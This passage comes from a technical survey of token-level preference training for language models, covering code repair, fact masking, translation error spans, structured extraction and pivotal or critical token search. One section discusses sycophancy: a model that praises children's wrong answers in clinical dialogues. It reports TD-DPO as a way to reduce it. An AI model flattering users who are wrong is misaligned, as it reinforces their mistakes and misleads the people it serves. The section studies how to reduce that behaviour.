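Compared with plain DPO, dropping the rejected ending alone lets the model solve three more HumanEval+ problems, raising the weight alone adds two, and doing both adds four. On MBPP+, each change alone adds two problems and the combination adds seven. Dropping the ending seems to matter at least as much as raising the weight, but differences of two or three problems are too small to rank the two changes with confidence.

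The benefit of the weight could also come from a larger effective β. When both endings stay in the loss, a weight of 2 on the middle nearly doubles β, because the opening cancels and the middle holds most of the difference. Training plain DPO with a doubled β would show how much of the benefit comes from aiming at the middle.

A weight of 5 did serious damage, which is clearer on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. The model passed the original tests on 147 problems, compared with 152 at a weight of 2. But 21 of those 147 programs failed the additional tests in HumanEval+, up from 8 at a weight of 2. Heavy emphasis on the middle seems to have produced code that handles the usual inputs but breaks on less common ones. The model may have learned local patterns at the expense of the whole program, but the experiment does not test the cause.

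### Marking errors by repairing them

Zhang and colleagues compare separately written programs. In *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead repair a faulty program and treat the changed lines as the location of the fault. They call their training method Target-DPO and their dataset CodeFlow.

GPT-4o writes a task, a program and tests. If the program fails, GPT-4o receives the error messages and revises the program, up to five times. About 37% of programs passed on the first attempt, and 67.5% passed by the fifth revision. The version that passes becomes the chosen response, and a random earlier version becomes the rejected one. An algorithm then finds the longest sequence of lines that both versions contain in the same order, and marks the other lines as changed.

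A revision may rename a variable or rewrite a comment as well as fix a fault, so some changed lines were never faulty. Wu and colleagues therefore discard pairs whose versions have the same syntax tree or differ only in comments, and use GPT-4o to remove other pairs without a real difference in logic. This reduced 104,000 examples to 59,000. The filter works on whole pairs, so an incidental edit can remain when the same pair also contains a repair. The tests are also limited. In a manual check of 100 samples, they were all correct, but often simple and likely to miss unusual inputs.

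The loss gives weight 1 to every token of the chosen program and to tokens on the changed lines of the rejected program. All other tokens in the rejected program get weight 0. As with the one-sided weights in the first section, the loss raises the probability of text the two programs share, with no opposing term to lower it, so much of the training resembles supervised fine-tuning on the correct program.

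The results support this. The table shows the average of seven scores from HumanEval, MBPP, their extended versions, LiveCodeBench and two parts of BigCodeBench, which tests programs that call many existing functions.

| Training on CodeFlow | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| Plain DPO | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 49.3 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the repaired programs only | 63.2 | 60.2 |
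| Target-DPO | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| Target-DPO with a likelihood term | 65.3 | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning on the repaired programs improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model with no instruction training, by 11.1 points, compared with 12.3 for Target-DPO. For the chat model, the gains were 1.8 and 4.1 points. Using the rejected programs helped in both cases, but Target-DPO looks far stronger when compared only with plain DPO than when compared with fine-tuning.

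On the hard part of BigCodeBench, the rejected programs helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B more. Working from a plain instruction, the model scored 14.2% before training, 14.9% after fine-tuning and 20.9% with Target-DPO. CodeQwen's score on the same tasks fell from 18.9% to 16.9%.

Plain DPO made both models worse, as expected from the account of near-identical pairs. The learning rate may have contributed, because Wu and colleagues used 0.00001 for models of this size, twenty times the rate in Lai and colleagues' Step-DPO runs. It is more surprising that the likelihood term failed, since one stopped the damage in the refusal experiment. The term would have been weak if its loss was averaged over tokens, as in some versions. In a 200-token program, its push on each token would then be about a tenth of DPO's at the start of training.

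### Masking the correct program as well

Masking the rejected program helped, but when Wu and colleagues also applied the mask to the chosen program, the model lost much of its general ability to write code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) reports the same problem in models trained to prefer secure programs over insecure ones using only the tokens that differed. The models began to write incoherent code that could not be parsed, which security analysers can wrongly classify as secure. Adding a likelihood term on the other tokens of the secure program corrected this.

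Zhang and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment and got a different result. The opening cancels out, so when they dropped the ending from both programs, only the two middles affected training. The HumanEval+ score fell by only one problem, to 87.2%, and the LiveCodeBench average fell from 33.9% to 33.4%.

Several differences could explain why this model kept working. Its middles were dozens of tokens long, it trained on 5,000 pairs instead of 59,000, and it learned from programs it had written itself. Zhang and colleagues also kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Training on the faulty part alone can evidently work, but keeping the rest of the correct program in the loss is safer when the data come from another model.

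### When the fault lies in several places

Tests show that a program is wrong but not which line is at fault, so both methods must compare it with a correct program to find the fault. They identify the same fault when there is only one. Suppose the rejected pens program also has a second fault, its last line, `return total + broken`. The line between the two faults, `broken = min(broken, total)`, is correct.

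Focused-DPO matches the opening and the ending of the two programs, which leaves one long middle from the first wrong operator to the second. The correct third line falls inside this middle, so Focused-DPO penalises it at double weight in the rejected program. Target-DPO compares the programs line by line and marks only the second and fourth lines. It therefore doesn't penalise the third line, but it still penalises a whole line when only one character is wrong.

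Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each of the two ways of locating the fault, using their own loss both times. The average score was 64.4 with line matching and 61.9 with shared openings and endings. Fine-tuning on correct programs alone gave 63.2, so penalising badly located code was worse than not using the faulty programs at all. Widening the mask by one or two lines on each side of a change also lowered the average. On six of the benchmarks, CodeQwen averaged 65.6 before training, 69.6 with the exact lines and 64.1 with the wider mask.

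Focused-DPO's own comparison, however, favors the simpler method, which treats everything between two programs' shared opening and ending as the faulty part. The model scored 87.8% on HumanEval+ with this method and 86.0% with a standard tool for finding changed lines, a difference of three problems. The choice of training pairs probably explains the result. Zhang and colleagues select programs that share long openings and endings, so few correct lines can fall between them. When a repair changes several distant lines, the simpler method includes much more correct code than the standard tool does.

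Focused-DPO samples ten programs per problem from the model it will train. Wu and colleagues estimate that CodeFlow required 10.4 calls to GPT-4o per task, and their filters later discarded 43% of the examples. But repairs gave better training data than sampling, with an average of 64.1 compared with 62.3 when each method used 10,000 pairs.

Focused-DPO also trains a model on its own mistakes, whereas GPT-4o wrote the faulty programs in CodeFlow. This difference could matter, because Zhang and colleagues found that the error-prone points of two code models overlapped by only 32% on the same problems. But Target-DPO improved several models despite the mismatch, and the chosen programs may account for most of that improvement.

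Tests can also locate a fault more directly if they cover smaller pieces of the program. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) treats each separately testable function as a step, so a failed test points to one function without the need to compare texts. This works only for programs that divide into such functions, and it could miss faults in how the functions fit together.

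*SkelDPO* (2026) aims the loss at the parts of a program that determine its speed, which need not contain a bug. It runs each candidate program 50 times to measure correctness and running time, then extracts a skeleton of the performance-critical code and focuses the preference loss on it. The two programs being compared can both be correct, in which case pass-or-fail tests would not distinguish them.

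## How can the loss be restricted to labelled errors in text and structured data?

To restrict the loss to errors in text such as a biography or a translation, developers need labels from a fact-checking model, a human annotator or an editor who rewrites the answer. They can't find these errors by running tests, as they can with a program.

### Masking by sentence

Answers to factual questions usually mix true and false statements. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave the false sentences of the chosen answer and the true sentences of the rejected one out of the loss. They build their pairs from the model's own answers:

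1. The model answers each question 32 times.
2. ANAH-v2, a fact-checking model, compares each sentence with a reference document and labels it as supported, contradicted, unverifiable or free of factual claims.
3. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share becomes the rejected response. Sentences without factual claims count as correct.

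Take two short biographies of Marie Curie, who won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911:

| Chosen | Rejected | Weight, chosen | Weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Same | 1 | 0 |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. | 1 | 1 |
| She died in 1934. | Same | 1 | 0 |

With C₁, C₂ and C₃ for the log-ratios of the chosen sentences and R₂ for that of the false sentence, the loss is

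L = −log σ(m), with m = β · [ C₁ + C₂ + C₃ − R₂ ]

Plain DPO would also subtract R₁ and R₃. Without R₃, the loss no longer penalises "She died in 1934" for following a false sentence. The opening sentence had no net penalty, so dropping R₁ creates a net push to raise its probability, as other one-sided weights do.

A label for a whole sentence can cover correct words as well as errors. In this pair, the words before the year cancel in the loss, but Gu and colleagues use separately sampled answers, whose sentences seldom match. The loss then penalises the correct words in a false sentence along with the wrong ones. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but knew of no checker that supplied them.

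Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. ANAH-v2 scored the answers, as did FactScore, a separate tool that counts individual facts.

| Training | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | Correct facts (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| FactTune: plain DPO, pairs ranked by FactScore | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| Plain DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
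| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask adds 9.1 points when measured by ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 when measured by FactScore. FactScore's estimate is more independent, because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data and the model may have learned to satisfy that particular checker.

The checker used to rank the answers also matters. According to Gu and colleagues, it is the main difference between FactTune and their plain DPO run. Replacing FactScore with ANAH-v2 gained 11.6 points on one scale and 0.8 on the other.

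More accurate chosen answers did not guarantee a more accurate model. In one variant, Llama had the reference document while writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones. After training, the model's score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's. It also wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, perhaps because it learned from the chosen answers to supply details that it could only have found in the document.

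On 183 requests for biographies, a task outside the training data, Mask-DPO raised the share of correct facts from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of incorrect facts per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so the improvement came partly from making fewer factual claims. The labelling rule may encourage this, since it counts sentences without factual claims as correct. FactTune reached a similar share, 38.0%, with 15.9 correct facts per biography. Gu and colleagues did not report how plain DPO with ANAH-v2's rankings performed on this task.

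Results on other abilities were mixed. Accuracy on MATH dropped from 52.7% to 47.7%, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.8% to 31.8%.

### Marking the error inside a translation

Human annotators can mark errors more finely. Professional translators had marked error spans, often just a few words long, in machine translations submitted to an annual competition, and had rated how serious each error was. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, train on these marks directly. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), needs neither preference pairs nor a reference model. It handles each translation in three parts:

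- Before the first error, ordinary fine-tuning makes every token more probable.
- Each marked span gets the loss −w · log(1 − P), where P is the model's probability for the whole span. The weight w is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones.
- Unmarked text after the first error drops out of the loss.

The span loss approaches zero as P does, so the downward push fades once the model has become unlikely to repeat the error.

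Using one probability for the whole span also avoids heavily penalizing tokens that are reasonable in context. Suppose a translator marks "disguise" as wrong, and the tokenizer splits it into "dis" and "guise". The model gives "dis" a probability of 20% and, after "dis", gives "guise" 99%. A separate loss of −log(1 − p) on each token would push down the logit of "dis" with a strength of 0.20 and that of "guise" with 0.99, even though "guise" is the natural continuation. The span loss pushes "dis" down with a strength of about 0.20, but "guise" with only 0.002.

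The training data contained about 28,000 translations from English into German and 31,000 from Chinese into English, roughly ten for each source text. Errors covered 11% and 14% of the tokens, respectively. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of translations that had the same source text but different total error scores. They scored the results with two automatic metrics, MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better).

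| Training | German, MetricX | German, COMET | English, MetricX | English, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning on all translations | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| Plain DPO | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| TWA | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

TWA clearly beat DPO for German. For English, the two methods tied on MetricX, but TWA did much better on COMET. COMET is the more independent measure because MetricX was trained on annotations from the same competitions.

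The comparison does not isolate the value of the error marks, because TWA also fine-tunes on good text and DPO does not. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple filter, fine-tuning only on error-free submissions and added human reference translations. It came close to TWA with the same references, with MetricX scores of 2.95 for German and 4.00 for English, compared with 2.88 and 3.97 for TWA.

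For German, most of TWA's advantage over fine-tuning on everything came from ignoring the text after the first error, which improved MetricX from 3.33 to 2.94. Leaving the errors out of fine-tuning had improved the score by 0.09, and penalising them had improved it by another 0.16. For English, ignoring the later text made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues reason that this text follows a mistake the improved model should rarely make, so training on it is of little use. Mask-DPO keeps correct sentences that follow a false one in the chosen answer, and Gu and colleagues did not test dropping them.

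### Weights by role in structured output

When a model writes JSON records, a short program can use the format to separate the values that determine whether a record is correct from the brackets and field names around them.

PVminerLLM2, a set of models by Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), extracts such records from patients' messages. In one message, a patient asks, "Do I call them or do they reach out when they get the referral?" A correct record for the first part of the question contains the code "PartnershipPatient", the sub-code "activeParticipation" and the supporting span "Do I call them". The scheme has 8 codes and 33 sub-codes, some close in meaning.

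Fodeh and colleagues weight the tokens in both responses by role: 2 for codes, 3 for sub-codes, 1.5 for spans and 0 for formatting. They double the weights of tokens that differ between the two responses, then rescale so that the nonzero weights average about 1.

The chosen response is the human annotators' record. The researchers make rejected responses by injecting errors, guided by the fine-tuned model's mistakes on held-out messages. They swap a code or sub-code for one that the model often confuses with it, delete a record, or insert a false one.

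Two further components complete the loss. One gives more weight to examples with rare codes. The other is a likelihood term that applies only to tokens in the chosen response whose probability is below a threshold. (The published formula compares a log-probability with 0.66, a condition that every token meets, but the accompanying text describes a confidence level.)

The table shows F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

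| Training | Code | Sub-code | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| Then plain DPO | 70.2 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| Then DPOP | 72.4 | 69.1 | 84.9 |
| Then DPO with role weights | 75.0 | 68.0 | 83.1 |
| Then DPO with the gated likelihood term | 77.9 | 74.4 | 84.1 |
| Then all components (PVminerLLM2) | 81.4 | 75.5 | 85.5 |

Role weights reversed part of the decline caused by DPO, but the model was still worse than before preference training. The gated likelihood term alone raised both label scores above that starting point. Fodeh and colleagues did not test the term and the weights together without the correction for rare codes, so it is unclear how much the weights add when the term is already used.

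Larger models gained less. The code score of Llama-3.3-70B rose by only 0.6 points. Training on pairs built from confusable labels can also overcorrect. For the small Qwen model, the score for the sub-code "build trust" fell from 50.0 to 33.3, while the score for the related sub-code "connection" rose from 65.1 to 77.5.

### A barrier for uncertain tokens

The same group made the likelihood term the centre of TAB-PO. It uses the plain DPO loss, with role weights only as an option, and adds a "barrier":

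L = L_DPO + λ · ( average of −log p over the chosen tokens with p < τ )

By default, τ is 0.87 and λ is 0.5. A correct sub-code with a probability of 60% therefore gets an upward push, while one at 95% gets none unless training lowers its probability below 87%.

The barrier is averaged only over tokens below the threshold, so it acts much more strongly on each of them than an ordinary averaged likelihood term would. If 10 tokens in a 200-token record are below 87%, each gets a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.0025 if the average covered the full record. DPO's weight on each token starts at 0.25 with the default β of 0.5. The barrier also raises the probability of uncertain correct tokens in a shared opening, where DPO does not.

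For 60% of the pairs, Fodeh and colleagues choose the record to corrupt and the false label based on how often the fine-tuned model mistakes one label for another. The other 40% reproduce ambiguities that experts noted during annotation. Besides the patient messages (PV-Miner), they use SciERC, a public dataset of scientific abstracts for extracting terms and the relations between them.

| Model | F1 measured on | Fine-tuning only | Plain DPO | TAB-PO |
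|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PV-Miner sub-codes | 66.9 | 65.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SciERC relations | 22.5 | 25.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PV-Miner sub-codes | 74.5 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciERC relations | 50.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | PV-Miner sub-codes | 80.1 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SciERC relations | 53.3 | 54.5 | 58.7 |

TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference losses in 39 of 42 comparisons across six models and seven scores. Plain DPO did little harm in most of these runs and sometimes helped slightly, so training on near-identical pairs does not always make a model worse.

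Ablations on Llama-3.2-3B suggest that a strong likelihood term matters more than precise targeting. The sub-code score started at 78.1. Raising λ to 2 gave 80.8, adding role weights gave 79.6, and using three rejected records per message instead of one gave 82.6. Setting τ to 0.95, which lets in many more tokens, left the score almost unchanged at 77.9. Fodeh and colleagues did not compare the barrier with an equally strong likelihood term on every token.

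Setting τ to 0.25 cut the score to 48.6. Fodeh and colleagues take this to mean that the barrier must protect enough uncertain tokens. But plain DPO, which has no barrier, scored 70.7, so missing protection cannot explain the whole drop. Averaging over only a few very improbable tokens may have made the push on each too strong.

### Sycophancy in clinical dialogue

A sycophantic model agrees with or praises a user who is wrong. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, study this in Chinese-language training dialogues for autistic children, in which praise for a wrong answer can reinforce the mistake. They build preference pairs in three steps:

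1. GPT-4.1 replaces a child's reply in a real dialogue with a wrong or evasive one.
2. A model fine-tuned on such dialogues writes the clinician's next line.
3. GPT-4.1 judges that line. If it is sycophantic, it becomes the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 makes the smallest edit that corrects it. Otherwise it becomes the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 edits sycophancy into a copy.

An algorithm finds the longest stretch of text that the two responses share, then repeats the search on either side of it. The remaining text counts as edited. In the rejected response, edited tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens get 0.5. All tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

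Suppose a child says apples are blue. The rejected response is "Good job! What colour is an apple?" and the chosen one is "Look again. What colour is an apple?" TD-DPO doubles the penalty on "Good job!" and halves it on the question.

The algorithm detects changed wording, whether or not the change relates to sycophancy. The edits were also larger than intended. The two responses in a training pair were only 37% similar on average, measured by edit distance.

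Lai and colleagues trained three models on 912 pairs. A human expert then judged their responses in 182 test dialogues. The table gives the share without sycophancy:

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Plain DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 60.4% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 64.8% | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 87.9% | 92.9% |

TD-DPO led plain DPO by between 9 and 17 of the 182 responses. Plain DPO also made the Qwen model less likely to stop at the right point, so its responses grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens on average and often contained repeated text. TD-DPO avoided this side effect, and its responses averaged 7.8 tokens.

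Lai and colleagues also varied the weights on the Qwen model, this time using GPT-4.1 as the judge. Repetition is the share of repeated four-token sequences.

| Loss | Without sycophancy | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 86.8% | 4.13% |
| Weights on the chosen response only | 80.8% | 5.28% |
| Weights on both responses | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Weights on the rejected response only (TD-DPO) | 92.3% | 0.33% |
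| Shared text masked in both responses | 87.9% | 0.45% |

Masking all shared text removed most of the repetition, but it eliminated sycophancy in only two more responses than plain DPO. Locating the edits therefore does not explain all of TD-DPO's advantage. Part of it may arise because one-sided weights give shared text, including the marker that ends a response, a net upward push. The variant that applies weights only to the chosen response pushes shared text down, and it did worst on both measures.

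The rejected responses were essential here. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on the chosen responses alone brought the share without sycophancy to only 68.1%.

Three clinicians also rated 50 conversations in which GPT-4o played the child, and preferred TD-DPO to the other models. Lai and colleagues did not test TD-DPO with real children.

### The cost and accuracy of labels

| Method | Source of the labels | Labelled unit | Effect of a wrong label |
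|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO | A fact-checking model with a reference document | Sentence | Training can promote a false sentence or penalise a true one |
| TWA | Professional translators | Span of text | A missed error becomes a model answer; a false alarm penalises good words and discards the text after them |
| PVminerLLM2 | Human annotators for the records, the format for token roles | Code, sub-code or span | The wrong code becomes the chosen one, with a high weight |
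| TAB-PO | Human annotators and experts | Record field; the barrier selects single tokens | The barrier raises a wrong code until it passes 87% |
| TD-DPO | GPT-4.1 for the edits, an expert to filter them | Run of changed text | Harmless rewording gets a double penalty |

Checking facts by hand is expensive because annotators must compare every sentence with long documents. In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the checker used in Mask-DPO on about 12,000 sentences that people had checked. They then repeatedly had it label more text and retrained it on the results, until the dataset held about 822,000 sentences. The checker's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. In the earlier *ANAH* (2024), the best purpose-built checker reached 81.0% and GPT-3.5 reached 47.9%.

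These figures depend on test labels that people made by correcting GPT-4's drafts, and they tended to leave the drafts unchanged. On HaluEval, a separate test, ANAH-v2 was right 81.5% of the time.

If labelling mistakes are independent, 89.6% accuracy per sentence means that all four labels in a four-sentence answer are correct about 64% of the time. The mask will be correct somewhat more often, because confusing a contradicted sentence with an unverifiable one does not change it.

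Wrong labels are especially risky when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical. Suppose two biographies both open with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and the checker wrongly marks the sentence as false in each. Mask-DPO masks the sentence in the chosen response but penalises it in the rejected one. Plain DPO would not have penalised it, because the opening is the same in both.

A limited set of labelled questions is more useful when it covers many topics. Using a third of the questions, Mask-DPO scored 69.0% with one question on each of 2,682 topics, but 65.0% with three questions on each of 894 topics.

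The finer marks that TWA needs proved much harder to automate. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to mark errors in translations. Only 14% of the characters it marked were inside errors that human annotators had marked, and it found 29% of the characters in those errors. Human marking may be less work than it seems, however. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of long answers in which people took about as long to mark the errors as to judge the whole answer, presumably because they had to find the errors either way.

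Cheaper labels still need checking. In TD-DPO, an expert discarded about 9% of the pairs GPT-4.1 produced because they broke clinical rules. TAB-PO has a different weakness, since its barrier pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This helps with the correct labels that the model most needs to learn, but it also trains the model to reproduce annotators' mistakes, for which the low probability may have been justified.

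## Can preference training be narrowed to a single token?

The narrowest preference pair has one token on each side, so it has no shared ending to penalise. To build such pairs, a developer has to find positions where one token makes a real difference. Sampling can reveal these positions in problems with checkable answers, and a list of unwanted phrases is enough to find them when the goal is to avoid those phrases.

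### Searching for the deciding token

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes pivotal token search, a method used to train phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. The method estimates the chance that the model will reach a correct answer from different points in a response. At each point, the model finishes the response many times, and the results are checked against a known answer or a set of tests. A token is pivotal if it sharply changes the chance of success.

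Suppose the model answers the pens question with "12 × 3 = 34 pens in the boxes", each estimate uses 64 completions, and the threshold is 20 percentage points.

| Text so far | Success probability | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 64 |
| 12 × 3 = | 72% | 64 |
| 12 × 3 = 34 | 5% | 64 |
| 12 × 3 = 34 pens | 4% | 64 |
| Full response | 0% | None needed |

The search finds the token by repeated halving:

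1. Success falls from 70% to 0% over the full response, so the search splits the response after "=".
2. The opening barely changes the probability, so the search drops it. The rest takes it from 72% to 0%, so the search splits that part after "pens".
3. It drops "in the boxes", which accounts for only 4 points, and splits "34 pens" into its two tokens.
4. "34" lowers the probability by 67 points, so it is pivotal.

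This takes four estimates, or 256 completions. In a 200-token solution with one sharp drop, halving needs at most nine estimates (576 completions), while checking every position would need 200 estimates (12,800 completions).

The better token can come from the completions the search has already sampled after "12 × 3 =". Most of them continue with "36", and sampling another 64 completions after "36" might show that success rises to 98%. The new pair has the question and "12 × 3 =" as its prompt, "36" as the chosen response and "34" as the rejected one.

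Abdin and colleagues search only problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. The search can miss pivotal tokens if success drops and recovers within the same stretch, because the two ends look alike and the search stops there.

The argument for isolating tokens comes from a solution by GPT-4o, with 529 completions sampled after each token to estimate the chance of success. One token, "(a", had a probability of only 12% and sharply lowered that chance, but the solution still ended correctly. Plain DPO would treat the full solution as a chosen response and strongly raise the probability of this harmful token, because improbable tokens have large gradients.

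Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one algebra problem, phi-4 could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. Training on such a pair steers the model towards methods it handles well.

Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO. The first used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from pivotal token search, and the second used about 850,000 pairs of full responses judged by GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues also tested each round alone.

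| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Pivotal-token round | Full-response round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

The pivotal-token round accounts for the whole gain on MATH. The full-response round helped more on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model is also the judge. But the two rounds used different prompts and kinds of labels, so the table can't show how much of the benefit comes from training on single tokens.

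### Critical tokens and cDPO

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) define the critical token of a wrong solution as the first token after which all 64 sampled completions fail and the success rate stays below 5% after every later token. They found such a token in all 100 wrong MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. In one solution, the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

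The critical token differed from the error that human annotators marked in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. When Lin and colleagues forced the model to use a different token at the critical position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded. This alone doesn't show that the position is special, since a fresh attempt from another position might also succeed. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) tested this using a different method to find critical tokens, and replacing them improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens.

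Waiting until the success rate reaches zero, at the critical token, can identify the problem too late. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first token where the rate drops sharply. They restarted Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to GSM1K, a set of problems similar to GSM8K, from just before each of these two tokens. The average success rate was 43% from before the first sharp drop and 12% from before the critical token.

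Sampling 64 completions after every token costs about 581,000 generated tokens per wrong GSM8K solution. For training, Lin and colleagues therefore replace it with contrastive estimation. They train one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on common wrong ones, and give each token of a rejected response the score

s_t = P₊(y_t)² / ( P₋(y_t) · Z )

where P₊ and P₋ are the token's probabilities under the "correct" and "wrong" copies, and Z makes the scores across the vocabulary add up to 1. (The square reflects the setting they used.) A low score marks a likely critical token. Their loss, cDPO, gives each rejected token a weight of 1 − s_t and every chosen token a weight of 1.

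In the pens example, suppose the copies give these probabilities after "12 × 3 =":

| Token | "Correct" copy | "Wrong" copy | Score | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 95% | 40% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 38 | 3% | 20% | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 34 | 2% | 40% | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

The rejected "34" gets almost the full penalty. Where the two copies agree completely, the score equals the token's probability. If both give "pens" a 95% probability after "34", its weight is only 0.05, so cDPO removes most of the penalty on a predictable shared ending. But a harmless word to which both copies give 30% gets a weight of 0.7 because other words would also fit. cDPO therefore applies a soft weighting to the whole rejected response and doesn't narrow training to a single token.

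The weights are also one-sided, so their net effect is to strongly raise the probability of predictable words in a shared opening. This resembles the effect of a likelihood term, which accounted for most of the gain in Lin and colleagues' comparison. The scores are averages over three models, and MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 30.1% |
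| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 70.1% | 30.9% |
| Plain DPO, better of two versions | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

The last two rows differ by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH500. The cDPO runs also used twice the learning rate to compensate for smaller weights.

Lin and colleagues put the computation for contrastive estimation at 0.002% of that needed to sample after every token. They leave out the 64 attempts per problem that supply the training solutions. Including these would probably raise the figure to 1–2%, which is still a large saving. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) saves computation differently. It starts from a correct solution, swaps each token for its most probable alternatives, and generates one continuation from each alternative. If every reasonable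 alternative leads to a wrong answer, the original token counts as critical.

### One token compared with whole solutions

Ko and colleagues compare single-token DPO with plain DPO and cDPO. They define a cliff token as one that lowers the success probability by more than 10 points plus an allowance for sampling noise. With 64 completions per estimate, the threshold is 18 to 24 points, depending on the probabilities involved. At each cliff, they test the ten most probable tokens and pair the cliff token with each one that avoids the drop.

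The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K problems. The last column counts the token positions that contributed to training.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM1K | MATH500 | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 78.2% | 48.1% | – |
| Plain DPO | 83.2% | 78.4% | 47.6% | 1,952,191 |
| cDPO | 84.7% | 81.7% | 49.1% | 3,232,251 |
| All cliff tokens | 84.5% | 79.8% | 50.5% | 39,708 |
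| Cliff tokens that were the model's top choice, but not near-certain | 84.6% | 79.6% | 50.8% | 20,848 |
| Near-certain cliff tokens only | 82.1% | 78.1% | 48.5% | 5,618 |

Training on all cliff tokens beat plain DPO on every test while using about a fiftieth of the token positions. It did better than cDPO on MATH500, worse on GSM1K and about the same on GSM8K. Finding these positions takes so much sampling that the method still needs a lot of compute. In a separate analysis of 1,610 solutions, Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours, or about two and a half per solution.

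Cliff tokens to which the model gives a probability above 99% were almost useless for training. On new problems, their average probability changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Lowering a token's logit by 1 relative to that of its only competitor reduces its probability from 60% to 36%, but only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The DPO margin measures change from the reference model, so the loss can fall substantially while the rejected token remains the model's first choice.

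### Final token preference optimization

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, set a target for the logits themselves. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains a model to avoid overused phrases. In stories by Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Paech and colleagues compared 2,000 stories from the model with human writing and made lists of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases. They then built the training data automatically:

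1. The model writes until a listed phrase appears.
2. A program goes back to the first token of that phrase, which becomes the rejected token.
3. The chosen tokens are the alternatives at that position whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen tokens "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The list already defines the fault, so success probabilities don't need to be estimated.

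The loss has three parts. For each chosen token, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit. The preference part is a weighted average of

log( 1 + e^(2 − Δ) )

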